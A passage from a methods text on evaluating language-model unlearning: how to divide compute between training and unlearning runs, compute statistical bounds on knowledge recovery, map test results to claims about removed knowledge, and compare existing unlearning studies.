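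The number of unlearning runs per trained model that makes best use of a fixed amount of compute is

J = √( (unlearning variance / training variance) × (training cost / unlearning cost) )

rounded up, where the unlearning cost includes testing. With the variances above, a day of training and six hours of unlearning and testing, J is √(4/9 × 4) ≈ 1.3, so the tester should run the unlearning twice on each model.

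#### Combining the runs

Each repetition should use new starting weights, a new order of training data and newly drawn facts, so that the result doesn't depend on the accidents of one world. The tester averages any repeated unlearning runs and calculates excess recovery, the restricted model's gain beyond the never-taught model's. For five repetitions, the upper bound is then

mean + 2.13 × (standard deviation / √5)

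where 2.13 comes from the t distribution. Suppose the excesses are 0.4, −0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Their mean is 0.4 and the upper bound is 0.8, within the 2% limit. If the last repetition had given 8 points, the mean would be 1.9 but the bound would be 5.2, and the restriction would fail. A tester who had run only one of the first four would have reported success.

### From results to claims

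The tests can now be matched to the four claims: the model doesn't show the knowledge, prompting can't bring it out, the weights don't contain it, and relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time. In the table, "supported" applies only to the prompts and attacks in the battery, and each row assumes that the earlier rows don't apply.

| Result for the restricted model | Not shown | Not promptable | Not in the weights | As costly as new |
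|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answers above chance when given only the question | False | False | False | False |
| It has also lost the retained facts | Supported | Open | Open | Open |
| Other people's birthplaces in the prompt bring out right answers | Supported | False | False | False |
| Held-out retraining, continued training or distillation recovers more than from the never-taught model | Supported | Supported | False | False |
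| It relearns the removed facts faster than the never-taught model, but not new facts | Supported | Supported | False | False |
| It learns removed and new facts equally faster than the never-taught model | Supported | Supported | Open | False |
| The battery fails to find the facts in the positive controls | Supported | Open | Open | Open |
| It relearns the removed facts more slowly than the never-taught model | Supported | Supported | Open | Supported |
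| Every difference is within the limit set in advance, and the battery exposes every positive control | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

Slow relearning doesn't settle the third claim, because the model may only be resistant to training. Even the result in the last row supports that claim only for the kinds of hiding that the controls represent, so a different attack could still find hidden knowledge.

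### How existing studies compare

The studies most often leave out tests of whether removed knowledge can return through distillation or prompting. Lee and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on its return through distillation. Of the groups in the table, only O'Brien and colleagues gave models the missing material in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be able to use such material, as filtered models can, but did not test this.

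Several studies meet a requirement only partly. Deeb and Roger had a never-taught model only for their invented birthdays, and Shilov and colleagues had one only for Spanish, which they left out of their relearning test. Glarou and Jaggi, and O'Brien and colleagues, used filtered models instead of never-taught ones. In three studies, unlearned models that quickly regained the knowledge served as positive controls, although the experimenters had not built them for that purpose. Lee and colleagues used several model sizes, but a different one for each task, and Shilov and colleagues varied size only when measuring leakage.

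Few studies repeat the training, though Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia losses over three training runs. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with one released model, as most researchers testing large finished models have to.

| Study | Taught from scratch | Never-taught model | Positive control | Swept attack strength | Distillation as a route back | In-context test | More than one model size |
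|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iofinova and Alistarh | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deeb and Roger | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Barely (7 and 8 billion) |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, except Gemma | Yes, except Gemma | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shilov and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
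| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
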